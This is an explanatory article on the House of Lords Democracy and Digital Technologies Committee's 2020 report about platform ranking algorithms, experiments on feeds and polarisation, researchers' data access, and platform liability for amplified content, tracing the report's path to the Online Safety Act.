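# The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee on algorithmic transparency and platform accountability

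## The committee, its 2020 report and how ranking algorithms work

The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee's *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020) is a British parliamentary report on how digital technology affects democracy and how the law should respond. Many of its 45 recommendations concern elections, schools and journalism. Others concern the algorithms that platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Google Search use to choose what people see. The committee used "platform" to mean a service that stands between its users and content it did not create. A ranking algorithm is the software that sets the order in which a platform shows items to a user. A recommender system is a ranking algorithm that picks items the user did not ask for, usually based on data about past behaviour.

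### The inquiry

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, appointed the committee on 13 June 2019 with the broad remit "to consider democracy and digital technologies". Lord Puttnam, a Labour peer and former film producer, chaired it. The government suspended Parliament in September 2019, which interrupted the committee's work until the Supreme Court annulled the suspension. The general election that December ended the committee's existence, and the new Parliament had to set it up again in January 2020. The members agreed the text of their report remotely because of the pandemic and published it on 29 June 2020. The committee ceased to exist on the same day, according to the House of Lords' page *Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee*, so any pressure for its proposals had to come from former members and other committees.

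The members received 83 written submissions and heard oral evidence from 66 witnesses, including academics, campaigners, regulators, ministers and staff of Google, Facebook and Twitter. They also talked to pupils and teachers from two schools. They ran no experiments, so their evidence on algorithms came from published research and testimony. Most of the outsiders who testified lacked access to the platforms' data, while the company employees had access but also had an interest in the outcome.

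A select committee (a group of members appointed by the House to investigate a subject) can recommend a new law, but its report is not binding. Only Parliament can pass a law, and in practice any substantial bill needs government support. By convention, the government is expected to reply to the committee in writing, usually within two months, but it may reject every recommendation. Platforms and regulators have no obligation to reply or act, although a regulator may choose to act on the report.

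### The Online Harms White Paper and the duty of care

The committee could build on a system of regulation that the government had already outlined. In April 2019 two departments published the Online Harms White Paper, a statement of planned legislation. It proposed a statutory duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect their users from harm caused by content or activity on their services. An independent regulator would write codes of practice explaining how to meet the duty. A platform would face sanctions unless it followed the codes or showed that it was doing better than they required. In February 2020 the government said that it was inclined to appoint Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telecommunications, as the regulator. Carnegie UK Trust (2020), a charitable foundation, welcomed the announcement and noted that the plan closely matched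 work that Lorna Woods, William Perrin and Maeve Walsh had done for the trust over the previous two years.

Ministers liked the duty of care for its flexibility. Sarah Connolly, a civil servant in the department for digital policy, told the committee that a regulator can change a code of practice far more easily than Parliament can change an Act. Ofcom would decide how much to ask of a company based on its size, the gravity of the harm and what it had promised its users. A service that advertised itself as a safe space would be held to a higher standard than one that offered robust argument. The committee called this approach sensible and designed its own proposals to fit it.

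The committee disagreed with ministers about which harms the law should cover. Connolly said that ministers wanted it to deal narrowly with harm to individuals, which they believed would also benefit the wider public. Tony Close, then a director at Ofcom, thought harm to individuals and harm to society were harder to separate, because false information about the coronavirus could injure the person who believed it and damage the country as well. The committee went further and asked for a duty of care that extended to "generic harm to our democracy". This wider duty matters for ranking algorithms because a change in the order of posts may alter what millions of people argue about without injuring any of them in a way that a regulator could identify. But it is also much harder to apply, because Ofcom would first have to decide what counts as damage to a democracy, and people with different political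 views tend to disagree about that.

### From the report to the Online Safety Act

The government first responded in July 2020, when Baroness Barran, a junior minister, told the Lords "how much we welcome the report", according to *Digital Platforms* (2020) in Hansard, Parliament's official transcript. Its formal reply followed on 1 September 2020, according to UK Parliament's *Government Response to the report* (2020). The Lords did not debate the report until 11 March 2022, more than twenty months after publication. By then Lord Puttnam had left the House and could only watch from the steps of the throne. In Hansard (2022), Lord Mitchell calls the government's reply "tepid and bland" and repeats Lord Puttnam's remark that a robot might have written it. Lord Lipsey, who opened the debate, said the problem was that the government had much less ambition than the committee. The minister, Lord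 Parkinson, conceded that the debate had been "too long in coming" and promised an online safety bill shortly. Six days after the debate, the government published its *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022), on a draft of that bill. The bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The Act covers search engines, sites that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter content posted by other users. It applies wherever the company is based, if the service has sufficient links to the United Kingdom. Ofcom enforces it. The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and the main duties to protect children in July 2025.

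The committee had asked for legislation within a year. When a minister could not promise even a draft bill before the end of 2021, its members complained that the law might not take effect until late 2023 or 2024, which they called "unacceptable". It took effect even later than that.

Seven of the fourteen speakers in the 2022 debate had sat on the committee and were defending their own work, so the harsh verdicts and these members' claims of influence both call for some caution. Lord Lipsey said that the parliamentary committee which examined the draft bill "flowed directly from our work". Lord Stevenson's account is better evidence, because he had sat on that later committee and not on Lord Puttnam's. He told the House that the report had influenced much of the later committee's thinking.

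Some critics did not want the government to do more. In the week of publication, the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for civil liberties online, responded with *Winners, losers, and unanswered questions*. It praised the quality of the evidence but objected to the committee's faith in a state regulator "with as yet undefined powers" as the judge of acceptable speech. In the debate, Baroness Fox argued similarly that officials and companies had come to use the word "misinformation" against reasonable sceptics, and that removing material under that label would itself create distrust.

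### How Google Search ranks pages

The dispute over regulation is partly about how much choice a platform exercises. The committee got its fullest technical answer from Vint Cerf, a vice-president of Google and one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols, who gave evidence on 9 March 2020. His account, in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), has two steps.

Ranking starts with human evaluators, who rate a sample of pages because the web has billions, too many for Google's staff to read. Cerf put the number of evaluators at about 10,000. They follow Google's published 168-page guide to what makes a website good, and a selected page may receive as many as nine separate opinions. Ratings depend heavily on a page's source. Cerf agreed with Lord Lipsey that the *Financial Times* and a popular newspaper differ in quality, and said that evaluators rate scientific publications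 and papers such as the *New York Times* well above some of the popular press.

The second step is machine learning. Engineers use the rated pages as training data for a neural network, a program whose many internal numbers they adjust until its output matches the evaluators' ratings. They then run the network over every page in Google's index, including those no evaluator has opened. When somebody types a query, Google combines the network's estimate of each page's quality with "other indicators" to order the results. Cerf did not list these indicators.

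The figure of 10,000 is unreliable as a count of people who rate web pages. Later in the same session, Cerf used it for people working on "trust and safety", and his colleague Katie O'Donovan said it referred to staff who keep Google's products safe, for instance by removing videos that break YouTube's rules. The Register (2020), a technology news site, reported the 10,000 as "moderators". The evidence does not make clear how many people rate web pages, though the method does not depend on the number.

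Extending a sample of human judgements to the whole web also produces mistakes that no evaluator would make. Lord Puttnam raised a case that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, had reported to the committee. A false claim that Muslims do not pay council tax had reached the top of Google's results, and Google's voice assistant had read it out. Cerf did not know of the incident, but replied that neural networks can be "brittle" and gave the example of an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a fire engine after someone has altered two or three pixels. The comparison is loose, because nobody had altered the council tax page to fool a classifier, but it illustrates the general problem that a network learns whatever features happened to go with high ratings in the sample, which a false page can also have.

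Google's written evidence contrasted its use of algorithms and user testing with subjective decisions about which websites are truthful. The committee was unconvinced, and wrote that the ratings ultimately depend on the opinions of the people who evaluate the pages, which is presumably why Google collects up to nine opinions. Collecting several reduces the effect of one careless or eccentric evaluator, but it cannot remove the judgements in the guide, because all the evaluators follow it.

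### How a social feed ranks posts

A search engine at least has a query to work from. Someone who opens a social media app has typed nothing, and the platform must choose among hundreds or thousands of posts that it could show. A common method is to predict engagement, meaning the chance that this particular user will react to a post in some measurable way. From records of past behaviour, the software estimates the probability of each reaction, such as a like or a comment. It multiplies each probability by a weight, which states how much the platform values that reaction, and adds up the results:

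score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

The post with the highest score goes to the top. Real systems predict many more reactions and add other rules, but an invented example with two posts shows what the weights do. In it, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 5% and 4%.

| Invented example | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment counts ten times as much as a like | Score if both count the same |
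|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.45 | 0.09 |

If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10, post A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and post B scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so B ranks first. If both reactions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks first, although the posts, the user and the predictions have not changed. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of *w*, the posts tie when 0.10 + 0.01*w* = 0.05 + 0.04*w*, which gives *w* = 5/3, or about 1.67. B ranks first whenever *w* is higher than that.

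Data about users cannot determine the right value of *w*. Engineers can test which weights keep people on the app longest, but someone must first decide that time on the app is the goal. The formula also treats a comment that thanks the author the same as one that insults them, unless the platform adds a separate prediction to distinguish them.

The committee meant this when it wrote that platforms, by ranking and recommending content, are "making de facto editorial decisions". O'Donovan had instead described Google Search as "reflecting what is on the internet" and not curating what the company wishes were there. She has a point about individual pages and posts, where the comparison with an editor is weak. A newspaper editor reads a story before putting it on the front page, but usually nobody at a platform has read the item at the top of a given user's screen. The comparison holds for a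 platform's general policy, which is set in the guide for evaluators or the value of *w* and applies to millions of items at once.

The committee linked platforms' ranking choices to advertising. Advertising funds the largest platforms, and advertisers pay for users' attention, so platforms have a reason to choose ranking weights that hold that attention. But the committee did not blame ranking for all the spread of harmful content. It noted that people also passed on such content through WhatsApp, which had neither advertising nor algorithmic recommendation.

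The remaining questions are what ranking itself adds and whether platforms' choices reward outrage or narrow what people see. If they do, someone has to be accountable for legal content that another person wrote but a platform pushed to a large audience. Regulators and researchers who want to check this need a way to examine the ranking system, because users see only the finished order, not the weights used to produce it.

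## Effects of ranking on public debate and researchers' access to platform data

The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee wrote that it had heard indications that the design of platforms makes people more hostile to their political opponents, but that the evidence was "far from strong enough to support effective regulation in this area". It was just as sceptical about targeted political advertising. In the committee's view, Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that boasted of its power over voters, had produced no robust evidence of any impact.

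Lord Puttnam expressed none of this doubt in his foreword to the same report. He wrote that a "pandemic of 'misinformation' and 'disinformation'" would destroy public trust if it continued, and that democracy would then "decline into irrelevance". The two passages are partly about different things, because false information can damage trust whether or not a ranking algorithm spreads it. Even so, anyone who read only the foreword would think the committee had proof of a harm, although fifty pages later its members left open whether that harm occurs.

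### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

A filter bubble is a narrow range of content that a platform's algorithm produces. An echo chamber is a narrow range of views that arises because people talk to others who agree with them, whether online or in person. A new law on algorithms might therefore widen the range of content a platform shows people, but it would not change echo chambers that form offline.

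The government told the committee, and wrote in the Online Harms White Paper, that social media algorithms can lead to filter bubbles. The White Paper suggested that platforms might need to show people a wider range of views. The committee thought such a prominent claim should have strong evidence behind it, but found that it did not.

Helen Margetts, a professor of the internet and society at Oxford, said that people naturally prefer echo chambers, and that the most perfect one would be relying on a single news source such as Fox News or the *Daily Express*. She said research suggested that most social media users see a wider variety of news sources than non-users. Cristian Vaccari of Loughborough University had found in several countries that people who used social media met opposing opinions more often there than in face-to-face conversation, where echo chambers formed more easily. Margetts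 said, though, that any evidence of filter bubbles concerned older people and parts of the American right, and the Oxford Internet Institute thought that a small portion of people online were in political echo chambers. The committee wanted the government to look at how platforms' design decisions affect what users see, instead of forcing variety on everyone, which it concluded was the wrong approach.

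This evidence is strong enough to refute the government's claim as a description of most users, but it does not test the effect of ranking. People who use social media may follow the news more closely than people who do not, and a user who sees ten news sources might have seen fifteen if the platform had ordered the posts differently. Measuring the effect of ranking requires changing the algorithm while keeping the users the same.

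### The argument about outrage

Witnesses also disagreed about whether platforms are "outrage factories". Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jennifer Cobbe of Cambridge blamed the advertising model because it gives platforms a reason to hold people's attention. Christoph Schott of Avaaz, a campaign group, thought this incentive might lead platforms to draw on simple emotions such as outrage and hatred, because those are popular.

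Vaccari replied, in effect, that the outrage already existed. He called Fox News the biggest outrage factory in the United States, and it was also the most shared news source on Facebook. Tabloids also produced outrage, and people who shared their stories were more likely to share misinformation. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, added that people with high media literacy tend to read more upmarket newspapers and share less disinformation. On this account, an angry feed partly reflects what its users liked to read before they joined. Facebook argued that it had no interest in contentious content because an ugly atmosphere does not make people click on adverts. Advertisers told the committee that they did not want to appear next to dangerous material.

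The committee accepted the point about advertisers and decided that outrage was not in platforms' "ultimate business interest", but that conclusion does not follow. Cobbe and Schott had said that companies pulled their adverts once they were told what the adverts were appearing beside, so the adverts had been running there until then. A platform can also use an infuriating post to keep someone scrolling and place the advert beside a harmless post further down. Much outrage, such as a furious row about immigration, is also not something an advertiser would call dangerous.

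A House of Commons committee later took the opposite view, concluding that it would be difficult to tackle the algorithmic amplification of misinformation without changing the advertising model that rewards it, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The government promised only to keep the matter under review. Vaccari's argument about existing habits is stronger than the one about advertisers, but it explains only where angry posts come from, not how much extra reach ranking gives them.

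### Experiments on feeds since 2020

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments around the 2020 US election, published in 2023. In one, they replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that people used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the academics detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The academics also found no effect on polarisation in another experiment, on posts from like-minded sources. The results concern one American election, and the academics could run the experiments only because Meta agreed to them.

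Other researchers tested X, formerly Twitter, without asking the company. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 of them completed the study. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed whenever they opened X. A language model then checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

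The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with a randomly chosen control group whose feeds were unchanged. In the first, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, where users could still reach them by scrolling. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts. After three days with normal feeds and seven with altered ones, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

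These effects are small, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. The first group saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, which changed feelings by about two points on a 100-point scale. Piccardi and colleagues equate this with about three years of growth in American partisan animosity, but they measured it a day after the experiment ended and do not know whether it lasts. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. All participants were partisans who used X on a desktop computer and already had a fair amount of politics in their feeds. *Science* published the final version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, in November 2025, and Northeastern Global News reports the same average shift of two points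 in each direction.

In one exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that holds in general, a feed that ranks by predicted engagement will spread hostility mainly because it promotes political posts overall, not because it promotes hostile ones over moderate ones.

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking, rather than one they had designed themselves, as Piccardi and colleagues did. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They did not need X's co-operation because the company offered both feeds to everyone. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had previously used the chronological feed and the rest the ranked one, so the researchers could measure the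 effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (percentage points) | Effect of switching it off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
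| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, except those on which party people supported and how warmly they felt about the other party. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear, liberal posts 3% more likely and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. People who left it kept following the accounts they had already picked up, so those accounts' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. If this is right, Meta's experiment could have found no effect even if the algorithm had influenced users, because the experiment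 switched the algorithm off after that influence had happened.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants had chosen their original feed, and people who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. The effect also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, and it was measured on one platform in one year under one owner.

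In the same data, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds. The algorithm therefore gave Democrats a slightly larger share of conservative posts. Their feeds were narrow mainly because of the accounts they chose to follow, which makes them more an echo chamber than a filter bubble. Among posts by political activists, however, the algorithm favoured those from the user's own side.

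The experiments support the committee's caution about polarisation. Two large studies found no effect and a third found a small one. The committee was also right to doubt that more varied content would cure it. Piccardi and colleagues cite one earlier experiment in which exposure to the other party's content reduced polarisation and another in which it increased it. But polarisation was too narrow a concern. X's algorithm moved opinion on Trump and Ukraine in one direction without making people like the other party any less, and a regulator who looked only for growing hostility would have missed that. All these experiments took place in the United States, so they are weaker evidence about British users.

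### The committee's plan for researchers

Researchers who work without a platform's cooperation are more limited in what they can do. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and they had too few participants to compare subgroups reliably. Piccardi and colleagues could not draw on all the posts on X, so the hostile posts they added to participants' feeds came from other participants' feeds.

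The committee had heard similar complaints in 2020. Ben Scott of Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, and Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, disagreed about how dangerous online manipulation was, but both wanted independent experts to see the data. Researchers who disagreed about whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers agreed that nobody outside the company could see what real, logged-in people were recommended. Vaccari said attempts to get Facebook to share more data voluntarily had failed, and that countries would have to make access a condition of doing business.

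Facebook had just released a large dataset about shared web addresses to Social Science One, a collaboration with academics. The committee welcomed this but noted that only selected researchers could use it. Social Science One had also found that Facebook took a restrictive view of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law. When members asked Karim Palant of Facebook whether the company would publish the legal analysis behind this view, he declined because its legal assessments are privileged and confidential. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the law forbade sharing the data or Facebook merely preferred not to. The committee observed that in some areas Facebook's commercial partners had better access than researchers did, which is hard to explain by privacy law alone.

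Its remedy began with a power for Ofcom to compel companies to assist research in the public interest. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, would then consult Ofcom and write statutory guidance on sharing data with researchers, so that a platform could no longer rely on a private legal opinion. Once the guidance existed, Ofcom would require platforms to do three things:

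- give researchers access to their APIs, the interfaces through which outside software draws data, at least equal to that of commercial partners;
- run surveys and experiments with researchers on matters of substantial public interest, with users' informed consent;
- build "clean rooms", physical or virtual, where researchers could analyse sensitive personal data without taking it away.

The committee wanted Ofcom to work with the public research councils on a rolling call for projects that needed otherwise unavailable data. Ofcom would sit on the panel assessing the projects, and the researchers would have to publish their results free to read. A platform that refused to help would breach its duty of care and face sanctions. Google already funded outside researchers whose proposals had passed its internal review, but the committee wanted academics and the regulator to choose the topics.

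The experiments are the most valuable part of this plan, because historical data alone rarely show whether ranking changed a user's opinions or the user's opinions changed what the algorithm showed. API access is the weakest part, because a right to equal treatment with commercial partners helps researchers little if the platform charges those partners high fees or closes the API to everyone.

### Access since 2020

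X withdrew academics' free access to its API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for seeing what was spreading on its platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *The Data Transparency Crisis*, by the Brazilian university laboratory NetLab UFRJ, gives an estimated cost of $72,500 under the API terms X introduced in 2026, which also cap each user at 2 million posts a month.

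Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which resembles the committee's clean room because researchers work inside closed virtual machines and cannot export data. But Meta decides who gets access, through a process that NetLab UFRJ calls arbitrary, so the library lacks the independence that the committee wanted. NetLab UFRJ also found that the tool performs poorly.

In June 2023, three years after the committee reported, the British government's Online Safety Bill still gave researchers no right to data. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2023), Full Fact and other groups asked ministers that month to support amendments that would create one. The Act that Parliament passed that autumn only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on the problem, which it did in *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services*.

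The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the Online Safety Act to let the government require companies to share data on "online safety matters" with researchers. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, from a technology-industry blog, calls the scope of this power potentially very broad. The regulations would have to specify whether it covers a feed's effect on political opinion. By September 2026 the power had not led to a working scheme. That March, the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce (2026) told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in written evidence that researchers' access was fragmented and largely controlled by the platforms.

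That taskforce is the closest thing the committee's proposal has to an heir. Smart Data Research UK, a publicly funded programme, set it up in 2025 to advise on how to use the new Act. Its co-chair Katharine Dommett, a professor of digital politics at Sheffield, had been the Lords committee's specialist adviser, as Smart Data Research UK's *Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce* records. The taskforce published its final report on 9 September 2026. Gardener (2026), in *Final report*, summarises three routes to data that it recommends:

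- Scraping means collecting public posts automatically. Researchers already do it, and the taskforce wants clearer legal guidance for them. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, adds that a later law could protect public-interest scrapers from legal action.
- Data donation means that users obtain their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. The taskforce wants a standard procedure for this.
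- A statutory intermediary, an independent body, would accredit researchers and give them secure access to data that platforms hold privately.

Scraping and data donation can begin under existing powers and need less help from platforms, but neither reveals the posts that an algorithm evaluated but did not show. The intermediary could obtain such data, but it is the slowest route because its governance, funding and operation are still undecided. The taskforce would give an independent body the role that the committee had proposed for Ofcom, so that the regulator would not help choose research on companies it regulates. The summary omits the committee's most useful demand, that platforms run experiments with researchers.

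Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a legal right to request non-public data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, for research on "systemic risks" such as disinformation. McNally (2025), in *Data Access for Research*, calls this the first mandate of its kind in the world. NetLab UFRJ's *Data Not Found* (2026) compared 15 platforms in the EU, Britain and Brazil, and NetLab UFRJ's *Foreword* reports that the same companies offer meaningfully greater access where regulation requires it.

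Researchers have to know what data to request, but *Seeing in the dark*, a paper on the Act's access rules, points out that platforms have refused data for so long that researchers may not know what they need. The paper argues for access to data on how a whole platform operates, not only on the activity of individual users.

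## Platforms' responsibility for content their algorithms recommend

The House of Lords Democracy and Digital Technologies Committee wanted to hold platforms responsible for harmful content that their algorithms promote to large audiences, although it doubted the evidence that platforms polarise people. Its main proposals concerned content that is legal but may cause harm, such as much misinformation and some abuse.

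### The argument about reach

Much of the argument came from Jennifer Cobbe, a Cambridge researcher who appeared before the committee with two Avaaz campaigners in February 2020. In the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2020), she argues that content by itself is not the problem. She says a conspiracy theory video seen by only ten people "is not a public policy issue", but becomes one when it gains a large audience and appears alongside a lot of similar content.

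Recommender systems can both bring an audience to a piece of content and supply similar content. Cobbe distinguished them by what they choose from. A news website might recommend only its own articles, and Netflix recommends only what it has licensed, so someone has already selected the material. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and TikTok recommend what users upload, without editorial review, and may show it to tens of millions of people. Christoph Schott of Avaaz cited a YouTube figure that recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend on the platform.

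Platforms also design these systems, so Cobbe thought that an algorithm's effects could not be separated from the company's priorities.

Limiting the reach of content restricts speech less than removing it does. If YouTube stops recommending a video but leaves it up, people can still search for it or send it to friends. Cristian Vaccari called this the difference between free speech and free reach. Lord Holmes, a member of the committee, later told the Lords that "there is no right to freedom of reach" (Hansard). Alaphia Zoyab of Avaaz said that when YouTube tested removing conspiracy theories from its American recommendations, views of those videos fell by 50%.

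The committee concluded that platforms should be responsible for content "that they spread at scale", though not for everything they host. It made three proposals:

- Ofcom's codes of practice should follow the principle that platforms are liable for legal but harmful content that they "rank, recommend or target to users".
- Ofcom should hold platforms responsible for content they recommend once it reaches a specific level of virality, or if the user who produced it has a large audience.
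- Ofcom should be able to fine platforms up to 4% of global turnover for breaching their duty of care, and to have internet providers block those that repeatedly fail to comply.

The committee supported its argument about speech with an example from John Stuart Mill. Mill thought the press should be free to publish that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law could punish someone for saying so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house. The committee suggested that a social media post might be closer to the speech than to the newspaper. But a newspaper reaches far more people than someone shouting at a mob, and Mill protected the newspaper. His example supports a rule against incitement, which could apply to a post with ten readers, rather than a rule based on how many people a post reaches.

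### Three hard cases

Cobbe used a video with ten viewers as an example of what regulators can ignore. The committee's proposal about virality excludes such a video unless its maker already has a large audience. But the principle for Ofcom's codes sets no minimum audience, and a platform ranks everything it puts in a feed, so taken literally, the principle would make YouTube liable for the video. The committee presumably meant the virality condition to limit the principle, but it did not say so.

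The committee's recommendations do not cover a false claim forwarded on WhatsApp, because WhatsApp has not ranked, recommended or targeted it. Such a claim can still spread widely without a recommender system, and the committee's summary calls more broadly for sanctions wherever harmful content "spreads virally" on a service. That wording would cover WhatsApp, but the committee's argument about algorithm design would not justify it. The committee would have needed a separate argument about WhatsApp's other choices, such as how many chats a user can forward a message to at once.

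The committee's examples of celebrity misinformation were the boxer Amir Khan and the actor Woody Harrelson, who posted material on Instagram linking 5G to COVID-19. Khan had 1.3 million followers and Harrelson two million. Their followers had chosen to see their posts, so a chronological feed would also have given them large audiences. The committee argued that platforms should be responsible in such cases because large creators are effectively in business with them. That argument fits YouTube well, since it gives creators 55% of the advertising money, according to Schott, but it fits Khan's case less well because the committee gave no evidence that Instagram was paying him.

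The committee gave two grounds for holding platforms responsible for content, the platform's recommendation of it and the size of its author's audience. It did not settle how the two were related or set a threshold for either. The level of virality that triggered responsibility would depend on the platform and the harm, so platforms would have to act sooner on more dangerous content. Lord Puttnam told MPs in September 2021 that the committee had "suggested it is roughly 5,000" (House of Commons Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation, *Oral evidence*, 2021), but the published recommendations do not include that number.

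A threshold of 5,000 would be very low for a celebrity. Khan's post would have passed it once 0.4% of his followers had seen it. Platforms would have to check almost everything that well-known people posted, as well as a great many posts by little-known people.

They would also have to check it quickly. Schott said that most sharing happens within 24 to 48 hours and that a fact-check typically takes three days. Lord Lipsey, who helped found Full Fact, said the charity had 26 employees and that an organisation like it did well to check six facts a week. Schott replied that few false claims go viral, so 100 checks a week could deal with the most important ones. At Lord Lipsey's rate, that would take about 17 organisations the size of Full Fact.

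### The missing baseline

"Freedom of reach" also suggests that a post has a natural audience, to which the algorithm adds. The size of the addition depends on what the reach is compared with. Suppose that a ranked feed shows a post to 250,000 people:

| Invented comparison | Audience without the ranked feed | Apparent effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A chronological feed | 200,000 | 50,000 more people |
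| No feed, so people find the post only by searching | 5,000 | 245,000 more people |
| The usual audience for this author's posts on the ranked feed | 300,000 | 50,000 fewer people |

The same post may have gained a little reach, gained a lot or lost some, depending on the baseline used for comparison. A chronological feed favours people who post often and at busy times, so it is not a neutral baseline. A law against amplification would have to specify a baseline, and platforms would have a strong interest in which one the law used.

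The committee's virality condition avoids this problem because it is based on a post's total audience, which a platform can measure. However, a platform could be liable for popularity that its algorithm did little to create, as with Khan's post. The committee could also have required evidence that the algorithm increased a post's reach, but Ofcom would then have needed a baseline for comparison.

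### Processes and outcomes

Facebook wanted regulators to focus on platforms' processes, and argued that targets for specific metrics could create perverse incentives. Katy Minshall of Twitter found this argument compelling. It applies directly to a virality threshold, because a platform that becomes liable for a post at 5,000 views has a reason to stop showing a questionable post at 4,999, whether or not it is harmful.

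The committee replied that good processes might not be enough if the business model itself caused harm. It also saw no reason why a regulator should have to suggest improvements to systems the platforms had built. But it accepted that Facebook's Karim Palant might be right to want discussions with the regulator before any fines.

The Lords committee and Facebook may have been closer than they sounded. Talita Dias, an Oxford legal scholar, explained the difference between intermediary liability and a duty of care to the House of Commons Sub-Committee on Online Harms and Disinformation. Intermediary liability makes a platform responsible for the content of a post, while a duty of care requires it to make its best efforts to achieve a result, so one harmful post does not prove a breach. The Lords committee wrote that platforms should be "liable for the content", but it put this principle into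 codes of practice under a duty of care. Its proposal was much stricter than the government's plan if Ofcom would judge each post, but if Ofcom would judge a platform's efforts, it would mostly examine processes, as Facebook wanted.

### Objections from free speech

Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, warned that the Online Harms plan would restrict speech between individuals on much broader grounds than existing law does. The Open Rights Group objected to companies removing legal political speech on Ofcom's behalf. It expected them to put protecting themselves ahead of protecting their users' freedom of speech. A post on the media-law blog Inforrm (2020) argues that if harm is left undefined, a regulator could write its own rules for online speech and have platforms enforce them.

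The committee said it wanted to limit the spread of harmful content rather than remove it. Ministers had also said that the law would not make companies take down specific pieces of legal content. This answers the objection about removal, but the regulator or the platform must still decide which legal posts are harmful before limiting their reach. Cobbe told the committee that if the government wanted to regulate harmful but legal speech, it should try to make such speech illegal and see whether the ban survived in court. Her case for regulating algorithms is therefore a poor basis for liability that depends on the content of each post.

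Dias expected large fines to push companies to "err on the side of censorship", mostly through automated removal. A company could instead leave a post up and quietly stop recommending it, but the author might never find out and so could not appeal. For someone trying to win an argument before an election, this may be little better than removal.

Avaaz proposed a milder remedy, showing a correction to everyone who had seen a false post. Schott said that in a test Avaaz ran with two American universities, corrections halved the number of people who believed the false claims. Corrections would not limit anyone's speech, though fact-checkers would still have to check the claims.

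### Weak evidence and harm to democracy

The committee had found the evidence on polarisation too weak to support regulation, but its case for liability depends on a narrower claim, that recommendation gives some harmful posts a larger audience. YouTube's test supports that claim, though the committee heard about it second-hand from a campaigner. Cobbe also said that algorithms mostly exacerbate problems that have deep social and political causes. A platform can share responsibility for a false medical claim reaching a million people even if it did not cause anyone's distrust of doctors.

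The proposed duty to prevent "generic harm to our democracy" is inconsistent with the committee's view of the evidence. To enforce it, Ofcom would need evidence about effects on society as a whole, which is the kind the committee had found inadequate. The Open Rights Group complained that the committee gave no explicit examples of such harm and that the idea was open to "both abuse and mundane bungling". The committee had described one fairly concrete harm. Young British Muslims who discussed politics on social media received racist abuse, which made them less inclined to take part. But this is harm to identifiable people, and Ofcom could act on it without a duty towards democracy. The committee's proposal would have been easier to defend if it had listed such harms and dropped "generic".

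### What became law

Lord Puttnam called the government's September 2020 reply "lamentable" and complained that it largely ignored the argument about reach. That December, the government's response to the *Online Harms White Paper* proposed duties on the largest platforms for content that was lawful but harmful to adults, according to the legal site MediaWrites. The committee could therefore still hope for part of what it wanted.

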